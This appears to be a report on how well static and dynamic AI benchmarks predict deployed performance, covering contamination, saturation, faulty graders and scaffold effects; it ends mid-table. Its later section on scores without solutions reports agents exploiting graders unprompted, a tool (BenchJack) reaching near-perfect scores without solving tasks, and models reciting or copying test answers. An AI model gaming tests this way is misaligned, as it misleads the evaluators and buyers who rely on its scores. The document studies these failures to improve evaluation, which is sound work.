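# Static Benchmarks and Dynamic Evaluation of AI: How Well Each Predicts Deployment, and What an Honest Report Must State

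## What a test score can and cannot say about a system in use

An AI benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. It consists of a set of questions or tasks, a rule for marking the answers, and a number that sums up the marks. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers compare them, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies critical of benchmarking, notes that the EU AI Act makes benchmarks one factor in deciding which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk.

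Most people who read these scores want to know how a system performs in deployment, when people use it for real tasks with real consequences. No benchmark measures that directly. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, concluded that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

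In a static benchmark, the classic form of AI test, every model gets the same fixed items (questions or tasks) under the same scoring rule. The score also depends on the scaffold, the prompts, tools and software that turn a model into a working system. Many papers call this a harness. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each answer or action counts as a success. The aggregate score is usually a plain average of these results.

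A test score depends heavily on what the grader checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent, a model that uses tools over many steps. The agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only the conversation would pass it.

A model is also only part of a system. Under the EU AI Act, it becomes an AI system only with further components, such as a user interface. Suppose a broadband company wants software to answer its customers' billing questions. Its staff write 500 test questions with reference answers, and give the model the account details needed for each question. The model answers 450 correctly, or 90%. The company plans to run the model with a set of instructions, a connection to the live accounts database, a tool that issues refunds, and a rule for passing hard cases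 to staff. It must decide whether that system may answer customers.

### From the score to the customer

A chain of five claims connects the 90% score to a decision, and each claim goes further than the one before it.

| Link | The claim in the billing case |
|---|---|
| Score on these items | The model answered 450 of these 500 questions correctly. |
| Accuracy on all items of that kind | It would answer about 90% of all questions written in the same way. |
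| The ability named | It is good at handling billing queries. |
| Performance of the deployed system | With its database, tools and instructions, it handles real queries well. |
| Outcome for users | Customers pay the right amount and get their problems solved. |

In measurement theory, validity concerns whether the steps from a score to a conclusion hold. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) follows a tradition from psychological testing and treats validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a score. On this view, no test is valid in general, because the same score may support one conclusion but not another. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, since the failure of one can be enough to undermine the conclusion.

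Even the score itself can be wrong. A program that looks for "£42.50" will mark an answer wrong if it gives the amount in words. Graders can also mark an answer wrong when it is better than the reference. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

The next claim reaches past the 500 questions to others like them. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy (on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (on the wider population of similar questions), and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that suffice for the step:

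- The items are independent of the model. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, breaks this one.
- The items are independent draws from a single population. The company's staff probably broke this when they wrote questions from memory, because people remember odd cases and write tidier sentences than customers do.
- There are enough items to keep the margin of error small.

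When a company says that a system with 450 right answers on a billing test "handles billing queries", it raises a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman: any set of observations fits several descriptions that agree on everything seen so far but differ on the next case. The 450 right answers fit "handles billing queries", but they fit "answers billing questions when someone has already looked up the account" and "recognises the stock questions that billing staff like to write" equally well. Another thousand questions written the same way would not show which description is right, though a customer's message such as "why is it more this month??" might.

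A test's predictive validity is the degree to which its results forecast results in a later or different setting. One problem in predicting how a deployed system will perform is that the scaffold changes between test and deployment. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own product, Claude Code.

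Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied about 31,000 agent runs on 22 benchmarks to find out which rankings would hold up under new conditions. Their reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked rather than from whatever else can disturb the ranking. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models when the scaffold was free to vary. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the model figure by about 0.10 at most.

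Other measurements make the scaffold look less important. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across benchmarks, the choice of model moved scores over a range 5.2 times as wide as the choice of scaffold did. On a set of hard coding tasks, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, exactly as many as rerunning the same test did. But a scaffold that matters little on average can still matter a lot to a particular model, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* found such pairings. The averages also give the broadband company little reassurance, because its scaffold has a refund tool and a live database, and its 500 questions involved neither.

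The last link concerns what happens to people, and here even a correct ranking of systems can mislead. Suppose staff read every draft before it goes out. Model A makes a mistake in 10% of drafts and model B in 20%, and across an equal number of drafts from each, staff catch 83% of the mistakes. Simple multiplication then predicts that wrong answers reach fewer than 2% of A's customers and more than 3% of B's. But suppose A's mistakes read smoothly, so that staff catch only 60% of them, while B's are clumsy and staff catch 95%. Now 4% of A's customers get a wrong answer and only 1% of B's. The numbers are invented; the structure comes from Reynolds, who writes it (with slightly different letters) as

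P(Z | S) = Σ P(Z | D = d, S) × P(D = d | S), summed over the possible draft outcomes d,

where S is the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the final result after review. The average catch rate supplies only P(Z | D). Putting that in place of P(Z | D, S) is safe if the score carries no further information about how review will go once the state of the draft is known, and in the example it does carry some.

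Reynolds argues more generally that two sound studies need not add up to a sound argument. In his hypothetical legal example, a model answers 90% of questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. Both figures can be true while a fifth of the finished memos omit the controlling case, because neither study measured omissions. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination because the tools searched trusted databases, but a later evaluation that Reynolds cites found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for two leading products.

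### Compass and certificate

Benchmarks still have uses, and their defenders usually claim less than the full chain from test score to performance in use. Koyejo's 2026 essay, *Compass and certificate*, separates two uses of a score. As a compass, a benchmark shows which of several models is better, or whether a change has improved one. As a certificate, it is supposed to show that a system is good enough to use. Only the ranking of the models matters for the first use, but the second requires the absolute score to be meaningful. A ranking can hold on a different test even when the absolute scores do not.

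In 1967 Michael Scriven, writing on the evaluation of educational programmes, drew nearly the same distinction between formative evaluation, done during development to improve a programme, and summative evaluation, done at the end to judge it. Koyejo thinks much of the quarrel over benchmarks comes from losing these terms, because critics object to benchmarks as final judgments while researchers defend them as guides to development.

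Who is harmed by a misread score also depends on who misreads it. The broadband company's engineers waste a week if they misread one while choosing between two prompts. If the manager who approves the launch misreads it, customers who had no say in the test pay the wrong bills. The manager can at least run a small pilot first. A regulator mostly can't, as Koyejo points out, and has to demand evidence in advance or act after the harm, while companies optimise against whatever threshold the rule contains.

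A high score alone doesn't certify a system either. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which is whether the benchmark evidence is enough to determine what action to take. Two models could both score 90% on the billing questions, even if one gets payment dates slightly wrong and the other promises refunds that the company doesn't owe. The company might reasonably launch the first and refuse the second, so the score alone can't determine the decision. A record of which questions each model failed might be enough, provided the 500 questions include some about refunds.

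### An old experiment on level and order

The clearest evidence that score levels and model rankings need not both hold up on new data comes from older work on image classifiers. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and through the 2010s researchers competed to build models that sorted its test images into 1,000 categories. By the end of the decade they had reused the same test images for years, and many suspected that the models had adapted to those particular pictures. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) returned to the original source, the photo site Flickr, and collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

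Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the old ones. The best model on the old images dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both tests, and the model that had been first fell to third, behind a model that had been fourth.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the fall. Chance was too small to explain it, since 10,000 images give a margin of about one point either way. If models had been adapted to the old test images, the newest should have lost the most, because their designers had had the longest to tune against those images. Instead, the newer and better models lost slightly less, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation was a difference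 in the images. When the researchers kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test. So a small change in how people picked the photographs, too subtle for a careful team to avoid, lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

If the same holds for the billing company, a second batch of 500 questions might well move the 90% a long way and still leave the better model ahead. It is less clear how far the result applies, because the replication tested only the step from one set of items to others of the same kind, with no scaffold and no users. Conditions have also changed since ImageNet. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that stable rankings were a feature of that era. Language models train on huge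 crawls of the internet, so a worse model can come out ahead because its training data included far more material resembling the test. Many current benchmarks also average over dozens of different tasks, and Hardt notes that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the leaders.

### What "dynamic" means

One response to these problems is to stop holding the test still. Dynamic evaluation covers any test whose content changes with time, with the model's answers, or with the course of an interaction. It comes in four main kinds:

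- Refreshed questions: the test's makers keep replacing or generating items, so that a new model faces some it can't have met in training.
- Adaptively chosen questions: a program picks each item in the light of the model's earlier answers, much as an examiner moves to harder questions after a run of correct ones.
- Simulated interaction: the system works in a staged setting, with tools it can operate and often a second model playing the customer, and what happens next depends on what it does.
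- Replayed real conversations: an unreleased model writes its own reply at some point in a conversation that a real user once had with an older one.

A test can be dynamic without being realistic. The company could generate new billing questions every Monday and still supply the account details with each one, which no customer does. An adaptive test can only choose from the items in its pool, so it can't cover disputed refunds if the pool has nothing on them. A simulated customer may be more patient and articulate than real customers with billing questions. Replay starts from real customers' messages, but those customers never saw the new model's reply, so we can't tell from the log what they would have written back. A static test of 500 messages, drawn at random from last month's inbox and answered by the complete system with its database connected, would be closer to the company's real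 use than many dynamic tests.

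## How fixed test sets lose their meaning

No model developer has seen the broadband company's 500 billing questions, which gives them an advantage over the famous benchmarks. A public benchmark that people care about quickly loses this advantage as its questions spread across the web and into training data. Developers also prepare their models for its type of question, even if they never use the questions themselves. The leading scores bunch together, and marking errors that hardly mattered when the best model got 30% begin to determine which model ranks first. Some of these processes mainly shift the scores, while others also change the order of the models.

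### Contamination

Developers train language models on text collected in bulk from the web, where most benchmark questions are available, often next to their answers. Copies also appear in code repositories, blog posts and teaching materials, so a developer can train on a test set by accident. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out.

The obvious way to check whether a model trained on test questions is to search its training data for them. Outsiders rarely have that data, so they search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the search results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the correct answer, word for word. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. This measures how easy the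 questions are to find online, not whether a given model trained on them. The rates for single subjects, such as 66.7% for philosophy, are based on only nine questions each.

If a model has memorized a question, it should find a reworded version with the same answer harder. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions twice, once as a paraphrase and once with the key terms described instead of named. On the described versions, the average accuracy of six older models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 lost 14.6 points each, while GPT-4o lost nothing. On the paraphrases, GPT-4o rose from fourth place to second.

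These numbers are not reliable enough to support strong conclusions. A hundred questions is a small sample, and GPT-4o may have an advantage on sentences that it wrote. The paper's breakdown by subject implies an average fall of 11.5 points, not 7.0. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, where guessing gives 25%, and that looks more like a fault in the set-up than a measure of the model's ability. The paper also reports signs of memorisation on 72.5% of questions, but one of the two signs it counted was filling in a missing word, which a good reader can often do in an unfamiliar sentence.

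Altering an agent's task serves the same purpose as rewording a question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested agents on versions of 89 familiar coding tasks in which other researchers had slightly changed the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, which narrowed its lead from 8 points to 5.5. The models may have been trained on the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder, or the developers may have tuned the models to that style of task without training them on the tasks themselves.

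What agents write while they work provides more specific evidence. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden grading tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In a task that asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, the newer model could list all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests enforced, though its instructions gave none. A well-read model might have guessed some of these ranges, since choirs have conventional ones, and an automatic judge counted the tasks. However, guessing and judging errors less easily explain the increase between two versions of the same model.

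#### Withheld copies

The cleanest way to test for prior exposure is to write extra items and keep them secret. If the secret items match the public ones in difficulty, a model that does better on the public ones has probably seen them before. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of this sort, in which models with a larger gap between their scores on public and fresh items tended to be more likely to reproduce the public items verbatim. The rank correlation was a modest 0.36, and many frontier models showed little sign of inflated scores. For *GIM* (2026), a new benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, ability estimates from the public and private items correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations, and no model's scores stood out as inflated.

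Publication alone doesn't ruin a test, at least not immediately. The damage depends on the specific combination of model and benchmark, which is why *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues against subtracting the same average correction from every model's score.

#### Models that write out the test

Sometimes a model's output is direct evidence that its training data included the test. A base model is a language model that its developer has not yet tuned to follow instructions, and it keeps producing text until the software stops it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them continue past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to produce the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers. In one programming problem, it reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original.

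The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model produced the whole question and the reference answer. ERNIE did this for 96.3% of the items in HumanEval (short programming problems), 80.1% in GSM8K (school mathematics) and 34.6% in GPQA (graduate-level science). The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9.1%, 0.8% and zero. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

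| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first to last partly because the scoring rule gives no credit for problems a model can recite. A model that can recite most of GSM8K could probably have solved many of those problems without memorizing them. Strict matching errs in the other direction, since it misses anything the model learned in slightly different words. These figures can't establish ERNIE's true rank, but they do show that its original five-point lead was worthless as evidence, which a reader of the leaderboard would have had no way to tell. Contamination at this scale distorts both scores and rankings, because the amount varies so much between models.

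### Training on the test task

Preparation can also raise a model's score without the model seeing a single test item. A developer might mix thousands of multiple-choice questions into the training data, or choose between two data mixtures by comparing the MMLU scores they produce. Most people wouldn't call this cheating, and *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) treats it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. The paper compares it to training at altitude, which left runners better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres up. The organisers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and in time everyone did it.

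No overlap search can detect this, because there is no overlap to find. The three researchers instead compared groups of models. They took 56 base models and split them at November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Scores rise with the amount of computation that goes into training, so a fair comparison has to hold computation constant. They fitted the equation

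A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C the computation spent on pretraining, c the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Then they gave every model the same extra training before the test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. The newer models' estimated advantage shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

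To check the method, they recreated the problem by training copies of the older models on the task data. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. Further training for both groups closed the gap again.

Another of their experiments suggests that the newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice, rather than memorised MMLU. Researchers usually score two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had no advantage under that scoring, but they led by 12 and 11 points on the same questions when the options were listed as in MMLU. When the lists of options were removed from MMLU, the newer models' lead there disappeared too.

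This kind of preparation raises scores, but the bigger worry is that it changes how models rank. On raw MMLU scores, the Qwen 1.5 family beat Llama 2 at every amount of computation, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After identical preparation, the three families scored nearly the same at any given amount of computation. A developer who chose between them on raw scores would therefore have chosen largely by how much each had been prepared for the test. More computation still went with higher scores after the correction, so comparisons between small and large models held up better than comparisons between families.

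The corrected score shows which model would be better after the same preparation, which is slightly different from what the raw score measures. That suits somebody choosing a base model to adapt. The broadband company, however, buys a finished model and may be unable to retrain every candidate. It might not want to, either, because preparation that matches the job is an advantage to the customer. Multiple-choice practice doesn't match the job, since billing complaints don't come with answer options. The study's models are also old and fairly small by now, with at most 70 billion parameters. The researchers found similar results for 36 chat models of the period, but we don't know whether the gap would close as much among today's largest systems.

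### Saturation

Even a sound test stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score about the same. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, collected mainly from developers' release documents and highly cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They use "stagnation" for scores that cluster well below that ceiling, because a new kind of model may still spread them out again.

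Their index of saturation is

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference, roughly the gap that luck in the choice of questions would produce. If the top five are level, S is 1. If the best leads the fifth by two standard errors, S is about 0.02. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 or more, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

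The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if a test with n items had only √n. For a 500-item test on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, their formula gives an index of 0.82, well into the "high" class. The usual calculation, which counts all 500 items, gives 0.01, close to the bottom of the scale. The researchers tried both methods and found that the ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The index also uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling, so it can't by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation.

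Comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the headline share. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. That trend wasn't statistically significant on its own, but age still had an effect when the researchers modelled all the factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index.

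Several popular remedies made no clear difference. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests showed no clear advantage once the researchers accounted for their being newer. Private test sets did no better than public ones, but the sample included only four private sets, too few for a firm conclusion. Tests with expert-written questions did seem less saturated than others of the same age.

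Saturation makes the top models hard to rank, but their scores can still be accurate. If a good test of reading meter numbers puts five models at 99%, all five can probably read meter numbers, which Akhtar and colleagues say would be good news. However, scores can also stop rising because the test is faulty.

### Faulty items and weak graders

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of coding agents. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The agent writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three engineers review each candidate task to remove bad ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

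OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to extra bugs that the description left out. These faulty tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark. An agent that relied only on the descriptions would therefore have struggled to score far above 84%, which means that much of the plateau in scores came from faults in the benchmark.

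The faults also gave contaminated models an advantage, because a model that has seen the original fix can pass a test that no one could pass from the description alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later release of the software, and the hidden tests required that parameter. OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced some of the original fixes or task text. Near the benchmark's ceiling, a model could therefore score higher than others because it recalled more.

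OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The leading pass rate on that benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If both figures are right, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks. Models can pass some broken tasks because the tests accept an incomplete fix.

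Faulty tasks are more common in medical and safety benchmarks than in coding benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent looked for instructions that omit essential information, computing environments that lack what the task needs, and graders that reject good answers or accept bad ones. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of tasks overall. The share was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety, where graders have to judge long, open-ended answers.

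Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings by the AI auditor, and 91% if partial agreement counts. If the stricter rate held across the whole collection, the 25.7% figure would fall to about 19%, though the sample came from only 12 prominent benchmarks. The auditor also missed 7 of 21 faults that the maintainers of one benchmark had fixed independently. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate tool that found 12 faults in a scientific benchmark, some of which made tasks unsolvable, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. A full audit of 50 complex tasks cost less than $15, so cost is no longer much of a reason to skip one.

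When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and model rankings shifted. Overly strict tests had been lowering scores. Lax tests raise them, and *SWE-ABS* (2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers generated plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them, strengthening 251 of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes, and scores fell by 14.56 points on average.

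*SWE-ABS* reports that all of the top 30 agents changed rank under its new tests, with the leader dropping to fifth and the agent in 25th place climbing to 14th. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.82, so strong agents mostly remained strong, but their exact ranks meant little. The new rankings also warrant some caution, because the researchers found that their tests were too narrow for 53 tasks and had to correct them.

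#### Scores without solutions

Weak grading can misjudge honest work. Worse, it can let an agent get the marks without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a tool that searches for such flaws under the conditions of a normal test run. It found a working exploit for each of the ten popular agent benchmarks they tried, and on nine of them it reached a near-perfect score without solving one task. It listed 219 separate flaws. The usual weaknesses are poor separation between the agent and its grader, answers the agent can access, and graders that are easy to satisfy or influence.

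Wang, Li and colleagues also cite cases of models exploiting benchmarks, which an audit like this doesn't measure. METR, an independent research group, found that two 2025-era models exploited the grading unprompted in more than 30% of runs. A coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own history. Such exploits can make scores wrong by any amount, and rankings come to favour models that use them over models that don't.

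This damage may also be the easiest to repair. BenchJack can propose patches, attack the patched benchmark and repeat. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this process cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%, and it fully patched two of the four within three rounds.

### What the defence of benchmarks can still claim

Given so many ways to fail, it is a little surprising that benchmarks ever worked. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* examines why a test that thousands of people reuse and tune against should still rank models reliably. Moritz Hardt, who leads much of this work and co-authored the study on test-task training, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In his book's abstract, on the institute's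 site, he accepts critics' points that benchmarks invite gaming and overfitting and that results often transfer badly to the real world.

Hardt's defence is that progress never depended on the absolute scores. A field that keeps the methods that move up the ranking and drops the rest needs only the ranking to be right. The ranking held up in image recognition, where the replication of ImageNet left the order of models almost unchanged. Writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt also reports a harder test. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data and made it as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order.

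That experiment also shows that the defence depends on equal preparation. Every design in it learned from the same data, so any difference in score had to come from the design. Language models don't share training data, since each developer chooses its own and keeps most of it secret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave their 56 models extra training to try to equalize preparation after the fact. Koyejo likewise notes that the ImageNet result does not show that a ranking stays reliable under contamination, saturation or uneven preparation.

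Rankings of language models are still informative when the gaps are wide. A correlation of 0.82 after half the tasks got stricter tests is still strong, and the public and private parts of GIM agreed almost perfectly. The order among close rivals, particularly those from different developers, becomes unreliable first, and buyers are usually choosing among close rivals. The broadband company could reasonably use a public leaderboard to rule out models that trail by 30 points. To pick among the top three, it would do better to use its own 500 questions, provided it keeps them off the web.

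## How benchmark scores compare with results in real use

Keeping 500 billing questions off the web stops them leaking, but it doesn't make them more like the questions customers ask. To learn whether a score predicts how well a model will serve customers, researchers have to compare it with a measure of real work. They do this less often than one might expect, and some of their studies get much closer to deployment than others. Some only compare a public test with a hidden one. In others, staff grade a model's work as they would a colleague's, and a few trials randomly assign people to work with or without AI.

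### What the tests leave out

A benchmark score can't predict performance on tasks the benchmark doesn't test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how well their makers had connected the questions to the ability they named. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, the latest from 2024, and searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and "language model", which left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445. For each benchmark, an expert recorded what its makers said it measures, which tasks they used to measure it, how they scored the answers, and what they concluded.

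Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a request in plain English into a working database query. About two in five took at least some of their items from data that was easily available, and only 17.1% drew any at random from a defined range of tasks. 53.4% came with some evidence that they measured what their makers intended. The most relevant figure for deployment is the 31.2% that compared their results with a more realistic setting.

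Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam, as an example of convenient data. Students sit it without a calculator, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which are harder for models. The broadband company's staff may have done something similar without noticing, if the bills in their questions are for £40.00 and their customers' bills are for £38.17.

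The shares are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. The sample also predates most of the agent benchmarks that developers now report, so benchmarks probably use real tasks more often today.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to measure how well benchmarks measure the abilities they claim to test. If many flawed tests all claim to measure mathematical reasoning, what their scores have in common should reflect that ability better than any single score does. Psychologists extract such common factors from human test results, but when researchers do the same with language models, the main factor mostly reflects model size, because bigger models do better at nearly everything. Computer scientists instead reduce benchmark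 scores to a few numbers and use them to predict performance on new tasks, but this method treats every score as free of measurement error.

Kearns combines the two in a model where size influences underlying capabilities, which produce the scores with some error. When applied to results from a public leaderboard of open models, this model removed the factor that had stood in for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' method did. This is useful evidence that scores carry information beyond the items tested, although the model predicted only other benchmark scores.

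#### Jobs without benchmarks

Some occupations hardly appear in any benchmark. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides 923 occupations into 18,797 tasks. A language model tagged each benchmark prompt with the O*NET tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts were tagged with it. The benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%, and only 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

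Benchmarks cover some fields much more fully than others. They cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, 21 of 51 office and administrative occupations (the group that includes people who answer billing queries), and only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Within legal work, they test lawyers' tasks heavily but barely test those of legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI.

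Mercor has a commercial interest in the gaps its map shows, because it sells evaluations and training data to companies across the economy. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes this business and announces that the company has raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The coverage figure is also lower because Mercor left out saturated benchmarks and tests that only ask questions, and capped the number of benchmarks per job family. The company acknowledges that any incomplete list will understate coverage, and calls the results provisional.

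*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports much higher coverage, with a set of agent benchmarks together covering 56.5% of work activities and the broadest of them, GDPval, covering 47.8%. This doesn't really conflict with the lower count, because it is easier for benchmarks to touch on a broad activity than to test a specific task five times. O*NET is also incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) describes a Stanford working paper that found 79 unlisted tasks in just six occupations by asking workers what they did all day. It isn't safe to quote any single percentage as the share of work that benchmarks cover, because the figure depends so much on how finely the work is divided.

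### Whether a ranking carries over

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging leaderboards by their predictive validity, which they define as a correlation between rankings. Rank the systems by their scores on the test, rank them again in a setting that the test is supposed to predict, and compare the two orders. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, which for rankings without ties is

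ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0.

Figures from Mercor provide an example. Mercor extended GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and five models have scores on both versions.

| Model | Public score | Rank | Extended score | Rank | d² |
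|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 1 | 61.8% | 3 | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 2 | 62.9% | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 3 | 57.8% | 5 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 4 | 58.9% | 4 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 5 | 65.3% | 1 | 16 |

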